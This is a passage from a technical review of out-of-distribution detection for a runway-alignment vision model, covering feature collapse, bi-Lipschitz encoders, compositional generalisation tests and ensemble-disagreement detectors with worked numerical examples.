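In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) apply the same kind of pairs to detection in driving. They want a detector that also identifies which feature makes an input unfamiliar, such as brightness, so that the vehicle can respond suitably, for instance by returning control to the driver. The detector has to run on a small computer inside the vehicle, so they train a small encoder to imitate a larger one that is already at least partly disentangled.

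A small encoder trained only to imitate the large one could mix the features again, so the training adds two constraints based on pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. "Adaptability" requires the change to affect the same numbers in the small encoder's output as in the large one's. "Isolation" requires the remaining numbers to be as uninformative about the change as they are in the large encoder. The training uses no outliers. In the reported tests on images from the driving simulator CARLA, run on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, the small encoder preserved detection performance. The guarantee is relative to the large encoder, so the small one can inherit any mixing of features from it.

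### Feature collapse and the distance condition

A disentangled encoder has learned to separate the feature values in its training data, but that training doesn't determine where it places inputs from outside the data. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate this by training a network to separate two round clouds of points on a plane, then passing a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squashed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point from an area with no training data landed on top of one of the clouds.

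Feature collapse, in which a model gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same representations as training data, defeats any detector that judges an input by its distance from the training data in the representation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks that end in a Gaussian process, a predictor whose uncertainty grows with that distance. After collapse, the distance is close to zero, so the model is confident on unfamiliar inputs. They also showed that the usual training objective for these models encourages collapse, because one of its penalty terms shrinks as the representations of the training points become more similar.

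The proposed remedy is to require the encoder f to preserve distances, at least roughly:

c × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ C × d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two inputs, the middle term is the distance between their representations, and c and C are positive constants. Such a function is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit prevents collapse, where different inputs share a representation. The upper limit keeps the function smooth, so a small change in the input can't cause a large jump in its representation. With c = 0.5 and C = 2, inputs 10 units apart must have representations between 5 and 20 units apart.

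There are three common ways to impose the condition. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that keeps the network's response to small input changes near a fixed value. It is easy to implement, but it doesn't guarantee the condition, and training can become unstable if the penalty's weight is wrong. A reversible network can reconstruct the input from the representation, so nothing can collapse, but it uses much more memory and can be hard to train. Valentin considers it too restrictive for the runway task. The most common choice combines spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch its input, with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

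The residual connections matter because limiting how much a layer can stretch distances doesn't stop it from shrinking them to zero. A residual layer computes x + g(x). If g can change by at most α times the change in x, with α below 1, the layer scales every distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, and a stack of L such layers scales it by a factor between (1 − α)ᴸ and (1 + α)ᴸ. With α = 0.5 and ten layers, this range is about 0.001 to 58. The condition holds, but an input could still end up a thousand times closer to the training data than it started. Other components can also weaken the guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a standard rescaling layer, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks, so they limited that as well.

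### Distance between pixels and distance in meaning

All three methods control distances between raw inputs, which for images means distances between pixel values. The condition Valentin wants concerns differences in meaning, which pixel distances may not reflect. For example, brightening every pixel of a 100 by 100 image by 10 levels moves it a distance of 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. Shifting a sideline one pixel wide and 50 pixels tall by one column changes 100 pixels. If the line is 100 levels brighter than the tarmac, the distance is again 100 × √100 = 1,000, but only this second change means that the aircraft has moved or turned.

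An encoder that preserved pixel distances would have to give both changes similar weight, although under Criterion 2 the first should not affect the content numbers. Both requirements can be met if the content numbers preserve distances in content and the style numbers hold the rest. But this needs a measure of distance in meaning, which Valentin acknowledges is hard to define. A smooth encoder that reduces an image's thousands of pixel values to a few dozen numbers must also map some different images onto the same representation, so it matters which differences it discards.

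### A hold-out test for collapse

Valentin therefore also proposes a direct test on a chosen content feature. The tester sorts the images by that feature, removes the top and bottom 10%, and retrains the model on the rest. They then find the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the model's values for the familiar images. The model passes if at most 2% of the removed images have values inside that interval. For the runway, the tester trains the model on offsets between −8 and 8 metres and then checks whether it gives recognisably different values for aircraft further out.

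If the model's estimates are accurate, the interval runs from about −7.84 to 7.84 metres, and the removed images fall outside it. But the 2% limit is strict. A model that extrapolates perfectly on average, but has a random error with a standard deviation of half a metre, would place about 12% of the removed images inside the interval, mostly those just beyond 8 metres. It would fail without any collapse. To pass, it would need a standard deviation of about 0.2 metres or less.

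The test can also pass a model that has collapsed. If the model's last step caps its estimates at 7.9 metres, every aircraft further out gets the value 7.9. These values are all outside the interval, so the model passes, but it can't distinguish an aircraft at 10 metres from one at 7.9. The rescaling step at the end of the thesis's model could have a similar effect, so the tester should run the test on the representation before that step. It would also help to check that the values for the removed images keep rising with the true offset.

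Because the test retrains the model, it evaluates a training setup rather than the particular network in use. This fits the thesis's definition of an in-distribution input. The test covers new values of features that somebody has listed, so other evidence is needed for new kinds of object.

### Does preserving distances improve detection?

In early experiments, Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two kinds of Gaussian-process model on CIFAR-10 photographs and used pictures of house numbers as outliers. With the distance condition, the AUROC was 0.959 for one kind and 0.958 for the other. Without it, the values were 0.498, about chance, and 0.876. The models without the condition also used an older network design without residual connections, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the condition. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct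 parameterization* (2024) builds the two constants directly into the network. Adding this to an existing detector improved its detection of letters and handwritten digits after training on pictures of clothing.

Later work suggests other ways to get the same benefit. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, left the trained classifier unchanged and took the representation from an earlier layer. They give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a mouse. In the middle layers, the mouse is still far from the cats, but by the last layer before the decision it has merged with them.

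To choose the layer, they compute the share of variation among the training representations that lies within classes. They discard layers where this share is below 0.2, because the classes there have shrunk almost to points. From the rest, they choose the layer where assigning each image to the nearest class average is most accurate. A simple probabilistic model fitted to that layer matched or beat methods that retrain the network with spectral normalisation, both at detecting outliers and in the quality of its uncertainty on familiar data. It also worked on a network without residual connections. The middle layers of ordinary networks evidently kept the information needed to detect outliers.

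The most recent broad comparison favours a method that uses the distance condition, but doesn't isolate the condition's effect. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods on 13 tables of real inputs with artificial target values, so that they could compute the correct uncertainty. SNGP, a Gaussian-process method with spectral normalisation, was one of the two that came closest to it. The ranking compares whole methods, and SNGP differs from the others in more than its normalisation. The study also used tables, not images, and scored agreement with the correct uncertainty, not outlier detection.

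Even when an encoder keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, the output built on it can give the wrong uncertainty, and SNGP has this weakness. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on 1,000 points, its intervals were wide in the regions without data. When they trained it on a million points from the same distribution, the intervals were narrow there too, because the approximation behind its output layer becomes more certain everywhere as data accumulate. Similarly, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass detected outliers well but had poorly calibrated uncertainty under gradual distribution shift.

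Researchers still use the condition. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes that spectral normalisation provides it, and offers appending the raw input to the representation as an alternative. Appending the input guarantees the lower limit because the representation then contains every pixel difference, but pixel differences are not differences in meaning.

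Researchers also disagree about how tightly a classifier should pack the examples of each class. Late in training, the representations of a class tend to shrink towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found that more neural collapse improves outlier detection but makes the network worse at generalising to new data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a training penalty that tightens classes harms detection. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) reports that compressing the representation helps on graph data. These findings can all be true, because tight classes leave more empty space around them, but this helps only if the encoder places unfamiliar inputs in that space. It doesn't help under feature collapse, a separate problem in which the encoder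 merges unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones.

### When every training image comes from one domain

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes feature collapse as particularly severe when all the training images are of one kind, such as chest X-rays or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They divide an image's features into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is. If every training image is an X-ray, the domain features don't help to tell one disease from another.

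Their theorem concerns an idealised classifier that keeps everything it needs to predict the label and compresses away as much of the rest as possible. They prove that if the training data come from one domain and the domain features x_d are independent of the class features, the representation z contains no information about x_d, or I(x_d; z) = 0. For example, a classifier trained on several animals might label a purple cartoon dinosaur as a dinosaur because colour never mattered in training. Real networks don't compress this completely, so Yang and colleagues also argue that even a small amount of remaining domain information makes detection unreliable.

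They tested this on medical, agricultural and satellite images, measuring the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Models trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits. Pretraining on varied photographs before fine-tuning on one domain did not solve the problem. A fine-tuned ResNet, a common image network, accepted 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of unfamiliar classes from its own domain. A detector with no useful information would accept about 95% of outliers, so these networks had lost much of the domain information but not all of it. The theorem describes the limit they approach, where all of it is lost.

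A pretrained network without fine-tuning had the opposite weakness. It accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of unfamiliar classes within the domain, because it had not been trained to distinguish those classes. Yang and colleagues therefore use two representations in sequence. They first use a frozen pretrained network, DINOv2, to check whether an image lies close enough to the training images, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. Images that pass go to an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned network's representation. Yang and colleagues report that this resolves the failure on images from other domains.

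The runway model is also a single-domain model. Every training image shows a runway, so the network can learn to estimate offset and yaw without encoding that a runway is present, and it could output an ordinary-looking offset for a photograph of a cat. A domain filter should reject that photograph, but it would add a second network and, at the 99% threshold, about two false alarms in a three-minute approach with one image a second. It would probably accept an image taken 12 metres off the centreline, because that image also shows a runway. Detecting that image would still depend on whether the runway model's own representation separates such offsets from the familiar ones.

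## Criterion 3: does the model handle familiar features in new combinations?

Even when the encoder recovers every feature correctly, the prediction can be wrong if that combination of features never appeared in training. Valentin illustrates this with two features that can each take the value A or B. The training data contain (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), but not (B, B). If the model answers a (B, B) input correctly, should the detector flag it?

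As with the eagle image, the answer is yes under the literal definition and no under Valentin's, if the output is fit to use.

Whether a detector flags (B, B) depends on what it compares with the training data. If the three known combinations are equally common, each feature has the value B in a third of the training inputs. A detector that estimates the probability of whole combinations gives (B, B) a probability of zero, but one that treats the features as independent gives it 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is too high to flag. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) uses this reasoning to argue that new combinations should not be a problem for a truly disentangled representation, since each feature is familiar on its own.

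Sometimes, though, a new combination of familiar parts is a new kind of object. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with a basket class that receives a picture of a cup. The cup's parts resemble those of a basket, but its handle joins the body differently. No known class is correct, so the detector should flag the cup. The paper's detector therefore uses one score for each part's appearance and another for how the parts fit together. The runway case differs because any offset can occur with any yaw, and both still have true values, so a new combination is no reason to flag the image.

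### Covering the combinations or simplifying the last step

One of Valentin's two remedies is to include every combination of the content features in the training data and to base the prediction on those features alone. For the runway, steps of one metre and one degree give 20 × 30 = 600 combinations of offset and yaw, which is feasible. But an aircraft's full position and orientation has six features, and 20 steps for each would give 64 million combinations. The remedy also covers only the final step, from features to prediction. That step never receives the hour, but the encoder still has to recover a yaw of 14 degrees from a dusk image, even if no dusk image in training had a large yaw.

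When the data can't cover every combination of features, Valentin proposes a much simpler model for the head, the step from representation to prediction. If a head adds one contribution per feature and outputs 0 for (A, A), 3 for (A, B) and 2 for (B, A), it must output 5 for (B, B). A large network could fit the same three values and output anything for (B, B).

Valentin argues that statistical learning theory offers guarantees for simple models. In their standard form, however, these guarantees apply to new examples from the training distribution, and (B, B) is not one. The simple head is right about (B, B) only if the features' effects add. If the two features reinforced each other and the true value were 9, we could not tell from the three known combinations.

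### A head without trained weights

In the model that Valentin proposes, the head is so simple that it has nothing to learn. Since training pushes each content number z towards a standard bell curve, while the true values are spread evenly over a known range [a, b], the head converts z to its percentile on the bell curve, Φ(z), and takes the same percentile of the range:

y = a + (b − a) × Φ(z)

A value of z = 0.5 is at the 69th percentile, because 69% of a standard bell curve lies below it. On a range from −10 to 10 metres, that percentile is −10 + 20 × 0.69, or about 3.8 metres. The encoder may have learned the scale backwards, with high numbers for aircraft on the left, so for each feature the builder needs a pair of images and has to know which one has the larger value.

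The calculation is correct only if the offsets in the training data are spread evenly over the whole range. Recorded landings would probably cluster around the centreline. If their offsets followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres, z = 0.5 would correspond to a true offset of 1.5 metres, but the head would still output 3.8 metres, and it has no weights that could correct the error. The method therefore replaces labels with a strong assumption about how the data was collected.

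In return, the head can't memorise combinations of offset and yaw, because its offset estimate depends only on the offset number.

The head also converts the encoder's spread σ into metres, by multiplying it by the slope of the curve at z:

σ_y = σ × Φ′(z) × (b − a)

With σ = 0.1, the estimate of 3.8 metres gets a spread of 0.7 metres. The slope is nearly zero far from the centre, so at z = 3 the same σ gives an estimate of 9.97 metres with a spread of 9 millimetres. If an aircraft 12 metres off the centreline produced that estimate, the head would be wrong by about 2 metres while reporting a spread of only 9 millimetres.

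### The hold-out test

Valentin's test removes a combination from the training data on purpose and checks how the model copes with it:

1. Train the model on a random 80% of the data and measure its performance on the rest. This is the baseline.
2. Pick a random sample and two of its features, such as an offset of 6 metres and a yaw of 10 degrees.
3. Remove every sample that matches it on both features, within a tolerance of 0.2.
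4. Retrain on what remains and measure the performance on the removed samples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 20 such results.

The model passes if all 20 results are within 10% of the baseline. If the baseline error is 0.50 metres, every result must be below 0.55 metres. The test takes 21 training runs, one for the baseline and 20 for the removed combinations.

The tolerance matters a great deal. A tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees either way removes about three of 10,000 evenly spread images, so the model has close neighbours on every side to interpolate from. If the tester first rescales both features to run from −1 to 1, a tolerance of 0.2 covers 2 metres and 3 degrees either way and removes about 400 images. Only the larger gap is much of a test of whether the model handles new combinations.

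A failure can have causes other than novelty. Because all 20 results must pass, a sound setup can fail by chance, as with the repeated style tests under Criterion 2. Some combinations are also harder than others, so it would be fairer to compare the retrained model with an ordinarily trained one on unseen images of the same combination.

A model can also pass this test and still fail on some combinations. Two content features and ten style features make 66 pairs, and 20 random draws test at most 20 of them. The average error can also hide an interaction between three features. Suppose a model fails only when a large offset, a large yaw and dusk occur together, and a tenth of the removed images show dusk. If its error is 80% above the baseline on those images and normal on the others, the average rises by only 8% and the model passes.

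The test also makes only one pair unfamiliar at a time. A model that has never seen this offset with this yaw may still recognise the offset from how it looks at this hour, because it has seen those two together. An image in which all three pairs are new would not give the model that help.

### Do vision models pass such tests?

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, built a stricter version. They removed a region of combinations for every pair of features at once, so each model needed only one training run. They trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets with known features, such as the shape, size and colour of an object. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model got every feature right.

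Accuracy was 11.6% lower on average than when one pair was removed at a time. Part of this gap may come from the smaller training sets, since the stricter split withheld 40% of the data and the pairwise split withheld 10%. But the number of familiar features mattered even when the amount of training data stayed the same. On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect when a test image shared all but one of its features with some training image, and did poorly when it shared only one. No model handled feature values that were absent from training, which supports Valentin's rule that the system must flag aircraft outside the operating range.

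The networks that did best had a separate subnetwork for each feature. On images of a robot arm, they got 70.8% of the unseen combinations right, compared with 41.6% for a standard network, but they used several times as many parameters. A smaller design, which separates only the first layer and the final classifiers, reached 54.0%. Even 70.8% would be far outside Valentin's margin if accuracy on familiar combinations were close to 100%, as it was for almost every model in the study.

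Adding more training images barely helps a model handle unseen combinations if the images show the same combinations as before. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise two features at once, such as a digit and its colour. When each feature had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images. Showing more of the combinations did help, and once the training data contained more than three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets. These results are optimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose each model's best training stage by its score on the unseen combinations.

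The two studies had different results with pretraining. Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks pretrained on photographs and then retrained in full generally did worse than networks trained from scratch. Uselis and colleagues kept large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 frozen, trained only a small classifier on their representations, and got better results than with networks trained from scratch. The studies differ in both models and training, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more. Results with the frozen models still improved as the classifier was trained on more combinations.

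### Do disentangled features help?

Researchers long expected disentangled representations to let models handle familiar features in new combinations. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) traces this hypothesis, for image-generating models, to work on variational autoencoders, the type of model Valentin uses. But Camposampiero and colleagues cite studies by Montero and others from 2021 and 2022 in which more disentanglement did not necessarily improve results on new combinations, along with other studies that found benefits in specific settings. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear.

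One reason a model can fail on new combinations, even when its inputs keep the features separate, is that later layers can mix them again. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a bright spot from its x and y coordinates, which were supplied as perfectly separated inputs. The training data left out a square in the middle of the picture, so the networks had seen every x and every y, but not the combinations inside the square. Given coordinates there, they drew several spots, blending memorised images that shared either the x or the y. Inside the networks, the two coordinates became more mixed from layer to layer.

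Their networks turn features into images rather than answers, so the result applies to a prediction head only by analogy. It still supports Valentin's preference for a simple head, because a deep network can undo the separation between the features it receives.

Small networks can also handle new combinations. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) trained an image generator on circles with three two-valued attributes: background colour, circle colour and size. The training data contained a basic circle and three others that each differed from it in one attribute. The generator drew all four missing combinations correctly, including the one that differed in all three attributes.

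Success on new combinations seems to depend on how the representation arranges the features. Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a representation is the sum of one vector per feature value, and these vectors are sufficiently independent, training a linear classifier on two combinations per value is enough for it to get all the others right. With ten offsets and ten yaws, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough.

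Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a form of the converse for features with two values and linear classifiers trained in the standard way on a fixed representation. Suppose the classifiers must predict every combination correctly, and their predictions must be the same whichever permitted set of combinations they are trained on. Then the representation must be such a sum, and the direction in which it moves when one feature changes must be at right angles to the directions for the others. A change of offset would then shift the representation by the same vector at every yaw.

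Existing models have this structure only in part. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of this kind explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with a higher share were also more accurate on unseen combinations. Measuring this share takes less compute than 21 training runs, because the tester only averages the representations of images that share a feature value and measures how well the sums fit. However, a correlation across models doesn't give a score at which a particular model is safe.

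### Flagging novelty or generalising to it

Criterion 3 requires confidence on some unfamiliar inputs, while a detector exists to be suspicious of unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma". They studied classifiers that train on extra outliers as well as normal data. A penalty pushes the prediction on each outlier towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that low confidence can serve as the warning. Their theorem gives a lower limit for the model's error under covariate shift:

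error ≥ C − √2 × √(L − log K) − 2d

Here K is the number of classes and L is the average penalty on the outliers a detector will encounter in use. L has a minimum of log K, reached when the predictions on all these outliers are uniform. The distance d measures how differently the available models can behave on shifted inputs and on outliers, and C is a constant that depends on the task. As training brings L closer to log K, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lower limit rises. If d is small, a model trained to give uncertain predictions on outliers must also give uncertain predictions on noisy pictures of familiar things.

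If shifted inputs and outliers are very different, d is large and the theorem's inequality is uninformative. Its error term is also the training loss, not the share of wrong answers, so an unsure model could still rank the right class first.

In the experiments, accuracy on noisy images fell as outlier detection improved. An ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly labelled 87.4% of noisy test images, but using its confidence to detect outliers missed 42.0% of them at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of normal inputs. POEM, one of the strongest detection methods, missed only 3.3% of outliers but correctly labelled 78.9% of noisy images. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of a penalty on outliers in steps, missed detections fell from 35.2% to 5.6%, while the error on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 18.5%. Li and colleagues also found that training with outliers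 improved detection of most new classes but could significantly reduce accuracy under covariate shift.

Zhang and colleagues address this by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Their classifier outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities (a Dirichlet distribution) instead of a single set. The distribution's average is the prediction, and its width shows how far the input seems to lie from the training data. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both predict 90% for the first class, but the second distribution is much wider. Starting from a trained classifier, they widen the distribution on the extra outliers and penalise any change in the average. The detector then uses the width, so the prediction doesn't have to become less confident.

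On CIFAR-10 this reduced missed detections to 5.9% and left accuracy on noisy images at 88.0%. On ImageNet-200, a harder dataset with 200 classes, accuracy also held up, but missed detections fell only from 58.2% to 49.1%. The method needs the extra outliers during training, which Criterion 6 forbids.

These accuracy figures cover only shifts caused by random noise, so they don't show whether the method would also protect accuracy on new combinations. Valentin's hold-out test could measure this with little extra work. The removed images already show whether the retrained model can handle a new combination, and running its detector on the same images would show how many it flags. If the model's error stays within the margin but the detector flags most of the images, the detector is reacting to novelty that doesn't hurt the model's accuracy.

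## Criterion 4: do retrained models agree?

Criterion 4 compares a prediction with those of other models that the same training setup could have produced. If five such models place an aircraft 5 metres left of the centreline, 2 metres left, on it, 3 metres right and 6 metres right, most of them must be badly wrong, and nobody can tell which.

The criterion applies to the numbers in the representation as well as to the final estimate. Comparing those numbers makes sense only if each one represents the same feature on the same scale in every model, and nothing ensures this when encoders are trained separately. Valentin's proposed model trains all the encoders with one shared decoder, which has to reconstruct the image from any encoder's numbers. This pushes the encoders towards a common representation.

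### Four statements behind the criterion

An ensemble becomes a detector if someone measures how widely its members' predictions spread and flags the input when the spread is large. Valentin separates four statements that this method relies on:

- If the models disagree, the input is unfit for use.
- If the input is fit for use, the models agree.
- If the input is unfit for use, the models disagree.
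- If the models agree, the input is fit for use.

If we class the models as either agreeing or disagreeing on each input, these four statements reduce to two claims. The first is that disagreement means the input is unfit, or equivalently that the models agree on fit inputs. If this is false, the detector raises false alarms. The second is that agreement means the input is fit, or equivalently that the models disagree on unfit inputs. If this is false, the detector misses unfit inputs.

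The claim that disagreement signals trouble is easy to defend. All the models reached a similarly low training error, so if their answers to one input are incompatible, either the input has no true answer or the setup can't generalise to it. Valentin's definition of an in-distribution input also requires the models' predictions to be close, so an input on which they scatter is not in-distribution. But the definition also requires that a true answer exists and that the stated uncertainty holds. Close predictions guarantee neither, so agreement is weaker evidence of safety than disagreement is of trouble.

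### How models can agree on a wrong answer

The simplest counterexample in the thesis is a set of linear models fitted to a small regression dataset. The models all end up near the same best line, whatever random seed or resampled data they are trained with. Suppose the true value equals x up to x = 10 and stays at 10 after that, and the training data stop at x = 10. At x = 20, every model predicts about 20, although the true value is 10. The models agree because they share a linear form. Valentin calls this "false generalization".

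Gaussian processes fail differently because, far from the training data, each returns to its prior, the prediction it would make with no data. Several with similar priors therefore agree where they have the least evidence. Their uncertainty intervals would be wide there, which would warn a reader, but a detector that compares only their predictions would miss the problem.

Functions that level off, such as the tanh or sigmoid at the end of many networks, can also hide disagreement. If one network computes 50 and another 500 just before a sigmoid, both output a value indistinguishable from 1. The head in Valentin's model levels off too. If one encoder gives an aircraft's offset number as 3 and another as 4, the head converts these to 9.97 and 10.00 metres. The encoders differ by one standard deviation of the training data, but their estimates differ by less than 3 centimetres.

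Finally, variational autoencoders, the type of model Valentin proposes, can all return the same prior. If no representation lets the model reconstruct an image well, the only part of the training loss that still matters is the penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution, which pulls every encoder's output towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Valentin says only that this might happen. The loss acts on training images, so what a finished encoder does with an unfamiliar image depends on how it generalises.

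If it did happen on the runway, every member would predict the centreline, as with the default value under Criterion 1, but with a spread of about 8 metres.

### Making the members differ

Valentin's remedy is to give each member a different strong built-in bias. Retraining with a new seed varies the members least. Changing the activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between layers, varies them more. For large inputs, a ReLU keeps growing while a tanh levels off, so two networks that agree on familiar images should disagree on strange ones. The most extreme option is to combine different architectures, such as convolutional networks, which apply small local filters, and transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another. Valentin conjectures that agreement between such different networks is strong evidence that an input is safe.

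The conjecture does not account for errors that come from the data. If a steady crosswind links the choice of runway to the yaw in the training images, a convolutional network and a transformer could both learn this link and then agree on the wrong yaw on a calm day.

Another suggestion is to give each autoencoder a different prior, so that the members fall back to different values. This doesn't fit well with the head described under Criterion 3, which converts each number to its percentile under the prior. If each head used its own member's prior, falling back to the centre of a symmetric prior would still give the 50th percentile, and all the members would output the centreline.

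For the proposed model, Valentin varies the activations across encoders, typically using five encoders. If each encoder has eight layers with ReLU activations, the builder replaces ReLU with tanh in one layer of each encoder, choosing a different layer from the third to the seventh each time. The encoders then train as usual.

### The 15% rule

Each member gives a mean and a standard deviation for every output. For each output, the system reports the estimate of the member whose mean is the median, so the offset may come from one member and the yaw from another. Valentin justifies this by assuming that the content features are independent. The system then averages the five bell curves into one distribution and computes the share of its probability that lies more than two standard deviations from the reported estimate, using the median member's standard deviation. The system flags the input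 if this share exceeds 15% for any output.

Even if all members made identical predictions, about 5% of the probability would lie outside that range. Valentin sets the limit at three times this probability, so choosing it requires no data. In the examples below, every member predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the median of their means is 1.0 metre, so the range runs from 0 to 2 metres.

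| Means of the five members (m) | True offset (m) | Probability outside the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | about 5% | accepted |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 | 1.0 | about 24% | flagged |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 6.0 | about 5% | accepted |

In the second row, the stray member has 98% of its probability above 2 metres. It makes up a fifth of the combined distribution, so it adds nearly 20 percentage points to the combined probability above 2 metres. In the third row, the system accepts an estimate that is 5 metres off, because the rule has no access to the true offset.

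The rule's strictness depends on the number of ensemble members. With five, one member triggers a flag if its mean is just over two standard deviations from the median. With ten, one member can raise the share only to about 14%, however far off it is, if the other nine agree exactly. Anyone who enlarges the ensemble therefore has to change the limit.

The rule also measures disagreement relative to the predicted uncertainty. If the members in the second row each predicted a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the range would run from −2 to 4 metres and the share outside would be about 9%, so the system would accept the image. This fits Valentin's definition, which allows a poor estimate if its interval is wide enough. Measuring it this way also helps with the head that levels off. The encoder that gave 3 predicts 9.97 metres with a spread of 9 millimetres, so a member at 10.00 metres is about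 three spreads away and counts as disagreeing.

False alarms could be a serious problem. If each member's stated uncertainty is correct and their errors are independent, their means would scatter by about the stated standard deviation. The share outside the range would then average roughly 14%, and the system would flag a large portion of ordinary images. It raises few false alarms only if the errors that differ between members are small compared with the stated uncertainty. If that uncertainty is correct, most of the error must then be common to all members, and comparing them can't reveal a common error.

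The thesis's tests for Criterion 4 would expose false alarms but not errors that the models share. Besides the usual inspection of flagged training and validation images, the tester runs the ensemble on a smaller set of easy images, taken in good conditions. The share it flags should be well below the false-alarm rate the builder accepts. The doctored copies from the hiding test can show how many bad inputs the detector misses.

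Valentin's best test of whether agreement implies safety is to check the training and validation images again, so the thesis heavily emphasizes the design of the ensemble.

### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

The usual kind of ensemble, a deep ensemble, consists of several models with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. Valentin acknowledges that deep ensembles detect outliers well in practice but wants a reason to expect them to do so in new cases. Later work found settings in which the members barely differ.

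For classifiers, the standard measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. If one network gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and another gives the reverse, the average is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks give 50/50, the entropy of the average and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero.

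Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed that this measure shrinks when each member is itself an ensemble. For example, if two networks favour "cat" and two favour "dog", they can be grouped into two mixed pairs that each average to 50/50. The pairs then agree perfectly, although the four networks disagree as much as before. In general, the averages of larger and larger groups converge to the same prediction, so comparing groups misses the disagreement within them.

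Kirsch tested this by sorting 24 classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs into larger and larger groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their disagreement on outliers (pictures of house numbers) fell towards zero. The AUROC for detecting these outliers from disagreement also fell modestly, though Kirsch judged the drop as large as the gap between the best detection methods and simple baselines.

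Kirsch suspected that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, members disagreed less as the networks got wider, both on familiar digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed stable. Kirsch also trained ten masks on one wide network, each switching on a different part of it, and the resulting sub-networks recovered most of the disagreement of a real ensemble. This is consistent with the explanation but, as Kirsch noted, doesn't prove it. On large pretrained image models, a similar method gave mixed results.

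In the digit experiment, AUROC rose slightly with width even as disagreement shrank, because the ranking of the inputs was preserved. Shrinking disagreement is more likely to undermine a fixed limit, like the one in the 15% rule, than a ranking. If the gap between outliers and normal inputs narrows, a limit that once separated them may end up above both. A threshold set from the current model's scores on normal data would change as those scores change.

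### Ensembles of graph networks

Graph neural networks are a stronger case of missing disagreement. They process data such as molecules or road maps, updating each point's representation from those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compared single networks with ensembles of five on eight datasets. Ensembles of image models typically assign about 20% more probability to the true test values than a single model. For graph networks, the gain was below 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression.

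Even these gains came mostly from better predictions. On two of the regression datasets, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the uncertainty of one randomly chosen member. This combination scored nearly as well as the full ensemble, so the members' disagreement added almost nothing. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern, and under covariate shift, where errors grew, the gain stayed below 3%.

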